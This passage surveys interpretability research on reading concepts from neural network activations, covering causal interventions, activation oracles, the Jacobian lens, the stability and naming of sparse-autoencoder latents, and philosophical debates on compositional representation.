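A probe may also find a direction that the network ignores. In *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2023) use Judea Pearl's distinction between three questions: "What if I see?", "What if I do?" and "What if I had done?" Someone who hears a rooster crow can predict sunrise, but silencing the rooster won't stop the sun from rising. Measuring a probe's accuracy answers only the first question. To test whether the network uses a direction, we must answer the second by changing the activation along that direction and watching the output.

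In such a causal intervention, the experimenter runs the network up to a chosen layer, edits the activation there and lets the remaining layers continue from the edited version. To remove a direction w, the experimenter subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

```
h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w
```

For the dog in the room, h is (3, 3, 0), and both w · h and w · w are 9. The experimenter subtracts (1, 2, 2) once and gets (2, 1, −2), the activation for the empty room. The later layers would then receive the same input as for an empty room, so any answer that depends on the dog would have to change. A real layer has thousands of numbers, and much of the difference between the two pictures may remain after the edit. If the network still answers "dog", its answer doesn't depend on this direction alone.

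Editing an activation to see whether the network's answer changes can mislead either way. If the answer stays the same, the network may hold the same information elsewhere. If it changes, the edit may have pushed the activation to values that never occur naturally, so that the later layers produce nonsense. In a good experiment, researchers therefore compare the edit with a random one of the same size and predict a particular new answer in advance.

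### Readers that answer in sentences

Even if a direction passes this test, researchers can use it to answer only one yes-or-no question, which someone has to think of first. In 2025, the philosopher David Chalmers argued for a more ambitious aim, which he called propositional interpretability. It would recover a system's attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting it to be hot, or assigning a probability to its being hot. Ideally, it would produce a log of all the relevant attitudes as they change over time.

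Woods's sentences about the dog with rabies show that a list of concepts does not capture everything a sentence means. Probes for "dog", "man" and "bite" might all respond to a text without showing who bit whom. Even if we knew the network represented the proposition that the dog bit the man, we would not know whether it treated this as true, as part of a story or as something the user was asking about.

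A reader that answers in sentences can at least state a proposition. To build one, researchers train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, an approach they call LatentQA. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested readers of this kind on tasks far from their training. The method works roughly like this:

1. Run the original model on a text and record some of its activations.
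2. Insert these activations into the reader's input, together with a question in English.
3. Compare the reader's answer with the correct one and adjust the reader's weights. The original model doesn't change.
4. After many such examples, give the reader activations and questions of a kind that it did not have in training.

*Building Better Activation Oracles*, a 2026 follow-up, lists three types of training material in the standard recipe: questions and answers about conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and ordinary web text. For the web text, the reader receives activations and predicts the words that came before or after them. This task needs no human labels because the answers are already in the text.

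In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used a model fine-tuned to play Taboo by leading the user to the word "tree" without saying it. The reader identified both this goal and the secret word from the model's activations. Readers with narrow training generalised well to unfamiliar cases, and adding more types of training data consistently improved them.

The main objection is that the reader is itself a language model with extensive knowledge of its own. Given activations from "The dog that bit the man had rabies", it may reconstruct the sentence. It can then use its own medical knowledge to answer whether the man is in danger, even if the original model computed nothing about his health. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this as a text-inversion confound, which makes the readers hard to evaluate.

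The Taboo result is open to a similar doubt, because the game consists of giving clues, and a reader that recovered those clues from the activations might guess "tree" as a human player would. A fair comparison would give the same reader the text without the activations and count only what the activations add. The remedies in *Building Better Activation Oracles* are better conversational data, activations from several layers and positions, training text that the model itself produced, and a stronger activation signal in the reader's input. The paper describes these remedies as only partial, and extra activations might even make the text easier to reconstruct.

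### A reader built from the model itself

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, derive their reader mathematically from the model they study rather than training it. They mainly study Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They warn that free-text answers from readers may be fabricated.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the last layer, it converts its activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes next. The Jacobian lens estimates which tokens a middle-layer activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text.

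For this, the researchers calculate how much a tiny change in each number of the middle activation would change each number at the last layer. The results form a table, the Jacobian matrix. They average it over many positions in a thousand texts, which gives one matrix J for each layer. To read an activation h, they compute

```
token probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h))
```

W, which is part of the model itself, converts the last activation to token scores, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable tokens are the readout. An activation in a single text might lead to the word "eight" for reasons peculiar to that text, so averaging is meant to capture a general tendency to produce the word.

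The lens gives each token its own direction in each layer. Usually only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once, so Gurnee and colleagues define the "J-space" as the activations that can be made by adding up a small number of them. The term "global workspace" in their title comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when many processes in the brain can use it.

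One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readout at the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model used this concept, they measured how much of the activation lay along "spider" and how much along "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. In the toy example, swapping "room" and "night" in the activation (3, 3, 0) would likewise give (3, 0, 3), the dog in a street at night. After the swap, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions with a hidden step, the answer matching the swapped-in concept ranked first in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

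The direction for "spider" might contain a little of the direction for "8", in which case the exchange would change the answer without going through any concept of a spider. To check this, the researchers also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the hidden step worked at layers about 17% earlier than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model uses that step before it has computed the answer.

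Another experiment applied the same exchange to many questions. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Such exchanges succeeded in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The results are imperfect, but they are the kind of evidence the test of use requires, because the same edit affects different questions differently, and each effect follows from the content of the concept.

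### What lies outside the J-space

The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations (how much they differ from one input to another), but it affects the model's answers more than that share suggests. Gurnee and colleagues also located the hidden steps by averaging activations from prompts that implied the same step. They split the resulting directions into a part inside the J-space, which carried roughly 10–15% of the variance, and a part outside it. Exchanging the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, while exchanging the much larger outside part did so in 28%. When they also held the relevant J-space values fixed, exchanging the outside part changed the answer as predicted in only 6%.

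In the most instructive experiment, researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations while it read a question. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the Spanish text.

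The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks, and a probe would presumably have found it in all of them too. But the model relied on it only to name the language or reason about it. So the same model, given the same passage, can use a concept for one task and not for another.

A broader intervention removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify text and find answers in a passage, so a good deal of competent language use seems to need no concept that this lens can read. In the strongest version of the experiment, however, its accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero, and it became much worse at translating, summarising and writing sonnets.

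### Objections to the J-space

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) is broadly favourable, but two of the contributions raise problems for treating the J-space as a layer of concepts.

Patrick Butlin and three co-authors object that the method takes its list of concepts from the model's token vocabulary. "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may each have a direction, although one would expect them to be a single concept. "Sheepdog" may have none, if the vocabulary splits it into pieces. There are also no separate directions for a dog that bites and a dog that is bitten. Gurnee and colleagues concede much of this. Their method shows that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are present but not how the model connects them.

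Butlin and his co-authors also suspect that the method is biased towards its own conclusion. It selects directions by their influence on later output, so their wide effects inside the model aren't surprising. This seems a fair criticism of the claim that the directions form a unified workspace, which the commentators consider unproven. It is a weaker criticism of the exchanges, because influence alone wouldn't lead a model to give the correct number of legs for an ant.

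Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how language models work internally, tried the method on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and considers the main findings replicated. Exchanging concepts between languages worked, but experiments on planning rhymes and on arithmetic failed. He says this may be because he made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. For questions with a hidden step, exchanging the answer directly always worked better than exchanging the step. "France" and "Paris" may therefore just lie in similar directions in Qwen, an explanation that Gurnee and colleagues had ruled out for Claude. Nanda thinks his questions were probably too easy. He believes that models store intermediate results in some such space, but expects the lens to miss some of its contents and to show others that aren't there.

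### Which tests do these readers meet?

The table shows how the three kinds of reader do on the five tests.

| Test | Linear probe | Activation oracle | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Passes, given labelled examples | Fails: an answer, but no location | Passes for concepts with a one-token name |
| Structure | Fails | Unproven: the relations may be the reader's own | Fails: a list of words |
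| Use | Needs a separate intervention | Needs a separate intervention | Passes for some tasks |
| Independence from denotation | Fails if the examples can't separate the concepts | Unproven | Passes in part |
| Independence from the label | Fails until someone tests further examples | Fails: the reader chooses the words | Passes in part |

The lens gets partial credit for independence from denotation because of an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" topped the readout, although the sentence mentioned no fruit and the model's output made no claim about one. So a concept can be active without an instance of it in the text or an assertion about it. The experiment doesn't test whether the model distinguishes two concepts that have the same instances.

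The lens has an advantage over a probe on the last test because its labels come from the words that a direction makes the model likely to say, rather than from a researcher. The exchanges further support these labels, since the direction labelled "ant" led to the right number of legs. But each label must be a single token, so the lens either misses a concept without a one-token name or shows it in pieces, as it does with "prompt injection". A method that learned its directions from the activations, without labels or a fixed vocabulary, might find such concepts, but someone would then have to work out what each direction meant.

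## Do sparse autoencoders recover a stable set of concepts?

Sparse autoencoders learn directions without labels or a fixed vocabulary, and some researchers hoped they would eventually list every concept a model uses. But such a list might depend as much on the method as on the model, and much of the research since 2024 has tried to find out how strongly the method affects it.

### More concepts than dimensions

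The toy layer's directions for dog, room and night are at right angles, so adding one of them to an activation leaves the scores along the other two unchanged. A layer with three units has room for only three such directions. A language model has thousands of units in a layer, but it seems to deal with far more concepts than units. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual explanation, called superposition, which is that the directions overlap slightly, making room for more of them than there are units.

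In an invented example, a layer with two units represents three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for a dog, (−0.5, 0.87) for a piano and (−0.5, −0.87) for snow.

| Picture shows | Activation | Dog score | Piano score | Snow score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Piano | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Snow | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Dog and piano | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
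| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a picture shows one of the three things, only the correct score is positive. When it shows a dog and a piano, both correct scores fall to a half but are still the only positive ones. When it shows all three, the directions cancel out, and the activation is the same as for a picture with none of them. So superposition works only if few concepts occur together in any one input. With thousands of units, the directions can overlap much less than these do, so more concepts can be active at once.

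Superposition would also explain why single units are hard to interpret, since a layer that represents more concepts than it has units can't have a separate unit for each one.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list f of strengths, one for each latent, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

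```
f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec
loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(f)
```

The encoder works like a large set of linear probes trained without labels. In the simplest version, σ replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder has one direction for each latent, multiplies it by the latent's strength and adds up the results. The first term of the loss is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt activation. The second, S(f), increases with the number of active latents or their strength, and λ sets its weight. A dictionary usually has many times more latents than the layer has units, so without the second term, infinitely many combinations of latents could rebuild the same activation.

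An autoencoder for the two-unit layer could have three latents, with the three directions above as both its encoder weights and its decoder directions, and biases (the b terms) of zero. For the picture of a dog, h is (1, 0) and the encoder's scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so f is (1, 0, 0). The decoder computes 1 × (1, 0), which recovers h with one active latent. For the dog and piano, f is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the decoder outputs (0.25, 0.43), which is half of the original h and gives a squared error of 0.25.

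A fourth latent can remove this error. We give it the direction (0.5, 0.87), for a dog with a piano, then double all the encoder weights and set every encoder bias to −1. Each of the first four pictures in the table now activates exactly one latent, and the decoder rebuilds its activation perfectly. This lowers the loss, but the latent for dogs is no longer active on a picture that has a dog in it. The loss measures only how well and how sparsely the latents rebuild activations, and the sparsest solution need not have one latent for each concept.

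Variants differ in how they keep f sparse. The original type penalises the sum of the strengths (the L1 penalty), which also makes them too small. TopK autoencoders keep the k strongest latents on each input and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount the early results in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found latents that each responded to one recognisable thing, such as base64-encoded text, and conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain a model's "true features". A year later, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model, and found that a larger dictionary had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. But in the 2023 work, the base64 latent had split into three in a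 larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded text, which complicated the conjecture.

### Changing only the random seed

Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If a dictionary listed the model's own concepts, two runs with different seeds should produce the same list, apart from the order. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports in an appendix that its training runs were robust to the seed, based on two seeds.

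Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both autoencoders saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed. Paulo and Belrose then paired each latent in one autoencoder with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity (1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles). They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

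By this definition, 42% of the latents were shared, compared with 30% for an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary matched nothing in the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, though one would expect them to overlap more if they were approaching a complete list. Earlier work had found over 90% of latents shared for GPT-2, but it used smaller dictionaries and the L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that penalty.

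Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report greater stability in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on a middle layer of GPT-2, and for each latent in one dictionary they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a similar direction. On average, about 75% did. About 52% of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the model and dictionary are different and a match required only similar decoder directions.

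The unstable latents also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable latents from the rebuilt activation, and separately removed four times as many unstable ones because those are active less often. Removing the unstable ones did much less damage to both the rebuilt activation and GPT-2's next-token predictions. Word fragments were mentioned in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents, against 11% for stable ones, while descriptions of stable latents more often mentioned phrases.

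When the researchers repeated the sparse autoencoder training on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. This suggests that the stable latents reflect something GPT-2 learned. Allen's chess experiment lacked this control.

The unstable latents of different runs also lie in much the same region of the activation space. The runs may be describing that region with differently rotated axes, as two surveyors could do for the same flat field, with neither set of axes more correct than the other. To test whether this could produce unstable latents, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers don't claim that all unstable latents in real models arise this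 way.

If this explanation is right, the activations determine the plane but not which directions in it to treat as concepts. An unstable latent would then reflect real structure in the activations without being a concept that the model represents along that particular direction.

Stability may depend a good deal on the kind of network. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to networks that solve physical equations and reports an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35 between latents matched across seeds. It calls the resulting dictionaries "different but equally valid".

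### Changing the size of the dictionary

A researcher also has to choose how many latents to train. Leask and colleagues studied the effect of this choice with eight autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time, and measured whether reconstruction of the activations improved. If it did, the latent had supplied missing information. If reconstruction got worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and was now adding it twice.

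They found many latents of both kinds, and small dictionaries turned out to be incomplete. When they increased the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the latents in the larger dictionary had no close counterpart in the smaller one. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary rebuilt the activations noticeably worse on texts where that latent was active.

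Other latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller ones, as if training had combined them. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Six latents can represent three colours and three shapes, but a blue square then activates two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination, it activates only one, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Adding the fourth latent to the dog and piano example is the same change.

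To see what such combined latents consist of, the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE was trained to reconstruct 49,152 directions from a dictionary of 2,304, using about four dictionary entries for each. The latent for Albert Einstein split into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The one for rugby included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

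The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions, which doesn't show that the Einstein latent is nothing more than this list. But Leask and colleagues make a good case that a latent in a large dictionary needn't be a basic unit. An engineer decided which Concepts were primitive in KL-ONE, whereas in a sparse autoencoder, whether "blue square" is one entry or two can depend on the dictionary size someone chose before training.

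### Latents with unexplained exceptions

Feature absorption, a problem named by Chanin and colleagues, is the most troublesome result for anyone who wants to interpret the dictionary. They searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, for latents that track the first letter of a word. This test is convenient because the correct answer is always known.

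In one of these dictionaries, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S". It activates on most such words, but not on "short". The model can still give the first letter of "short", and a linear probe can still detect it in the activation. That information comes from latent 1085, which responds to "short" in its various spellings. Latent 1085's direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's does, but on "short", latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does.

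Switching off latent 1085 made the model much less likely to answer S. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction, switching off the rest had no significant effect. So latent 1085 did supply the first letter.

Sparsity explains why this happens. "Short" always starts with S, so an autoencoder with one latent for the word and another for its first letter has two active latents whenever the word occurs. It can represent both with one active latent if it adds the S direction to the latent for "short" and leaves the S latent inactive. Chanin and colleagues produced the same effect with artificial data. When four features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned a correct latent for each. When they made one feature occur only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped responding whenever the more specific one was present.

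Absorption appeared in every language-model autoencoder tested, and more often in larger and sparser dictionaries. It occurs because one feature always accompanies another, so it could affect most ordinary concepts. Every dog is an animal, for example, so a latent that looks like "animal" might actually respond only to animals other than dogs. Checking only the texts that activate the latent most strongly would not reveal this, because the latent is inactive on the exceptions.

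### Can better training repair the dictionary?

One proposed remedy is to nest dictionaries. The first part of the dictionary must rebuild activations by itself, and so must each larger part that contains it. The exceptions to a general latent in the first part can't be left for later, more specific latents to handle, which should discourage absorption. A variant, HierarchicalTopK, requires one dictionary to work well with either few or many active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues compared it with other types of autoencoder on the same layer of GPT-2. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

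| Type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The types that rebuild activations more accurately are less stable. Longer training helps only up to a point, since about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable after ten billion tokens. One way around the trade-off is to collect the latents from several runs, remove near-duplicates, keep those most likely to reappear and briefly train a new autoencoder that starts from them. The resulting autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents, but this method requires training several autoencoders first.

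*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) tests a different remedy, a restriction on the weights during training. It also counts shared latents in more than one way. A looser count requires a similar direction somewhere in the other dictionary, and a stricter one requires the encoder and decoder to give the same match, as in Paulo and Belrose's experiment. Any stability percentage should therefore come with its definition of a shared latent.

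All this work improves agreement between runs, which is necessary for a dictionary to describe the model, but not sufficient. The sparsity penalty is the same for every seed, so absorption could well produce the same gap in the same latent every time. A nested dictionary might reduce absorption, but a higher share of stable latents doesn't show that it does.

A sparse autoencoder partly passes the test of address. Every latent has a number and a direction, which locate it precisely and, if the latent is stable, probably also locate something in the model. But the concept "starts with S" is split between latent 6510 and others such as latent 1085, and an observer who finds one of them can't tell from the dictionary where else to look.

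### How latents get their names

Tens of thousands of latents are too many to label by hand, so researchers use a separate language model to label them. They usually run a large amount of text through the network and collect passages that activate a latent to different degrees. The language model then writes a short description of what these passages have in common.

To score the description, the researchers give it to a model with new passages and ask which ones activate the latent. For each latent, Paulo and Belrose used 100 passages that activated it and 100 that didn't, so guessing would be right about half the time. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a quarter of the descriptions scored above 0.8.

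A high score shows that the description fits the passages, not that the latent is one of the model's concepts. Some latents that appeared with only one seed had high-scoring descriptions, such as "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which scored 0.87. In Gerasimov and colleagues' control experiment, even autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could get high scores. That network had learned nothing, but some latents will still respond to particular words or punctuation marks, and a language model can describe those accurately.

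Names can also be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports a latent that picked out places in Italy almost perfectly, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase almost perfectly in English but was inactive on the French translation, so its name was too broad. Both mistakes fit McDermott's warning about suggestive names, though here a machine generated the names.

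### Comparisons with simple methods

If latents capture a model's concepts well, they should be useful for detecting those concepts and changing what the model does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared latents with simpler methods on both tasks. For each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, it sampled 500 concepts from the automatically generated names of Gemma Scope latents. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, including difficult cases that used a related word in another sense.

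For detection, each method scored texts for the presence of the concept. Its AUC is the probability that it scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For steering, the researchers changed the activation while the model answered ordinary requests. For a latent, they added its decoder direction. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the request and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

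| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen by labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | – |

The difference in means is the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. This very simple method beat the latents on both tasks, although, unlike the named latents, it needs labelled examples.

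The detection scores provide little evidence about the model. The classifier in the last row only counts words and uses no activations, yet it does nearly as well as the best methods, so one can largely recognise these concepts from the vocabulary of the texts. The steering scores are more informative, because a method can raise them only by changing what the model writes.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested detection on 113 existing datasets, covering subjects from grammar to whether a headline was on the front page. For each dataset, they used held-out data to choose the best of five ordinary kinds of probe, then repeated the selection with latent-based probes as an additional option. They chose a latent-based probe for 14 datasets, but average performance on the test data fell slightly. The latents didn't help when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

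One exception involved a well-known set of sentences that people had labelled as grammatical or not. A latent that responded to ungrammatical text did not match some of the labels, many of which turned out to be wrong. This latent did considerably better than an ordinary probe on the mislabelled sentences. The ordinary probe could also find such errors, though, and the researchers conclude that it offered most of the same insights.

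These are fair tests of usefulness but rather indirect tests of whether the latents are concepts. As Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge, even a list of the model's true concepts might improve on ordinary probes only slightly, since a probe with enough examples can find a direction without the list. The comparisons also leave out the main advantage of an autoencoder, which is that researchers don't need to know in advance which concept to look for.

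### When a name fits the inputs but not the outputs

A small experiment in AxBench tests the names more directly. Wu and colleagues compared the latent that each name came from with the latent that best detected the named concept in labelled examples. Switching to the second latent raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so the original names had often been poor guides to what activates a latent. Steering scores fell slightly. The linear probe also detected concepts well but steered poorly, with nearly the best detection and the worst steering in the table.

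So a latent can be active on almost exactly the right texts even though strengthening it does little to make the model write about the subject. The name "baseball" would then accurately describe when the latent is active but mislead readers about its effect. Strengthening the latent may not make the model discuss baseball, and switching it off may not stop the model from doing so. The automatic procedure can't detect this problem because it names and scores latents using only input passages. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor steering partly to the automatic names, which tend to describe single tokens rather than more abstract ideas.

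Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested that explanation. They replaced the automatic names with tags that people had given to posts on the Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". For each latent in two layers of a Gemma 2 model, they measured how often it was active in each post and how well this predicted each tag. They removed latents that seemed to have little effect on output, kept the 50 best matches and steered the model with them. Steering with these latents worked almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that scored 0.615 in AxBench, but less well than simply asking the model. The names also described the latents' effects surprisingly accurately, even though Jørgensen and Hansen had chosen them from the inputs alone.

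This is good evidence that some latents have names that fit both their inputs and their effects, and that AxBench had underrated them. It is weaker evidence about the dictionary as a whole. Wu and colleagues started with a list of concepts and tested whether the latents could handle them. Jørgensen and Hansen let the method choose the best-matching pairs, so their results leave out any latent that nobody can match to a tag.

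A latent passes the test of independence from its label, because its training involved no names and it would work the same way under any other name. But observers' beliefs about a latent often rest on its automatically generated name, which may come from a few dozen passages, so the name is best treated as a guess. Researchers can support or refute it by checking how the latent responds to difficult cases and by changing the latent's strength, but they have to do both for each latent.

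A name that survives these checks might still not carry over to another run. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes that researchers who match latents across seeds also test whether removing each latent in a pair has the same effect on the output. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed this test rose between layers 6 and 11. The paper leaves open whether a latent that passes would keep its name in the other dictionary.

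## Are the relations between concepts readable as well?

Even a perfect list of latents would lack the relations between concepts that Brachman's epistemological level includes. KL-ONE records, for example, that a vice-president is a kind of officer, that a company has officers, and that "a company with exactly three officers" gets its content from its parts. Finding such a level in a network therefore means finding kinds, roles and composition as well as concepts. Philosophers were already arguing in the 1980s about whether an activation could have parts.

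### Can an activation have parts?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn started much of the argument with *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Connectionism is the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks. In a typical connectionist model of the time, the researcher labeled each node, and the links only raised or lowered the activity of other nodes. Nodes for "dog", "man" and "bites" therefore couldn't show who bit whom, and probes for those concepts have the same problem.

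Fodor and Pylyshyn based their main argument on what they called systematicity. Anyone who can think that the dog bit the man can also think that the man bit the dog. If thoughts are built like sentences, we would expect this, because the two thoughts use the same parts in different places. A network with a separate node for each thought could easily have one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a system of structured symbols, much as transistors do in a computer, but the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would only be the hardware. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) presents this as a dilemma, in which connectionism offers either mere association or merely an implementation of structured symbols.

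The second option is a problem for a connectionist psychologist but not for someone who wants to inspect a network. A network that implemented structured symbols would contain the explicit concepts the inspector is looking for, though the inspector would still have to find them.

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, proposed a way to build structure into a distributed representation. His tensor products use one vector for each thing (the filler) and one for each part it can play (the role). Suppose "dog" is (1, 2), "man" is (3, 1), "biter" is (1, 0) and "bitten" is (0, 1). To bind a filler to a role, we multiply each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives a small table. To represent a whole sentence, we add the tables for its filler-role pairs.

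```
dog as biter      man as bitten      the dog bit the man
  1  0              0  3                1  3
  2  0              0  1                2  1
```

To find out who did the biting, we multiply each row by the role (1, 0), entry by entry, and add the products. The first row gives 1×1 + 3×0 = 1 and the second gives 2×1 + 1×0 = 2, so the answer is (1, 2), the dog. The role (0, 1) recovers the man in the same way. "The man bit the dog" produces a different table, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the representation distinguishes the two sentences.

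These roles make the example almost too easy, since the first column of the final table simply is the dog vector. If we use (1, 1) for "biter" and (−1, 1) for "bitten" instead, the table becomes

```
 −2  4
  1  3
```

and neither (1, 2) nor (3, 1) appears in any row or column. But multiplying the rows by (1, 1) gives (2, 4), and half of that is the dog. (We halve it because the role vector multiplied by itself is 2.)

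In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989), which addressed the attack on connectionism, the philosopher Tim van Gelder named each case. A representation has concatenative compositionality if it physically contains its parts, as a written sentence contains the word "dog". It has functional compositionality if a general procedure can build it from its parts and recover them, whether or not it physically contains them. The second table has only functional compositionality.

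Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that parts that aren't physically there can't cause anything. This seems too strong, because each unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum, and two units with weights of ½ on the numbers in each row would produce exactly (1, 2). Only experiments can show whether a trained network has such weights. Some philosophers also replied that a language of thought never required physical containment, so a network with functional parts would have one. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* distinguishes critics who look for a flaw in Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasoning from those who, like Smolensky and van Gelder, offer counterexamples to their conclusion.

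A tensor product shows that a distributed representation can have parts, but an observer can't read them without knowing the roles. We could also split the last table using the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the fillers would then be (−2, 1) and (4, 3), which stand for nothing. The numbers alone don't determine the right split, so an observer has to find out which one the rest of the network uses.

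### Explicit rules, tacit knowledge and mere conformity

We can also ask whether a rule such as "every dog is an animal" is readable in a model. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) applies a three-grade scheme to language models, which the philosopher Martin Davies published in 1990. One grade is explicit knowledge, where a system stores the rule and retrieves it to produce an answer, as KL-ONE does. Another is mere conformity, where the system's answers match the rule. Budding imagines a network that tells cats from dogs. Its answers may match both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat", so conformity doesn't show which rule the network follows, if either.

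Tacit knowledge lies between the two. The network doesn't store the rule as a statement, but one internal mechanism is responsible for all the answers that the rule covers. Davies calls this causal systematicity. A network might answer many questions about the Eiffel Tower through one shared mechanism that links it to Paris, or it might have memorised each answer separately. The answers would be the same either way, but altering the shared mechanism would change all of them, while altering one memorised answer would leave the rest unchanged.

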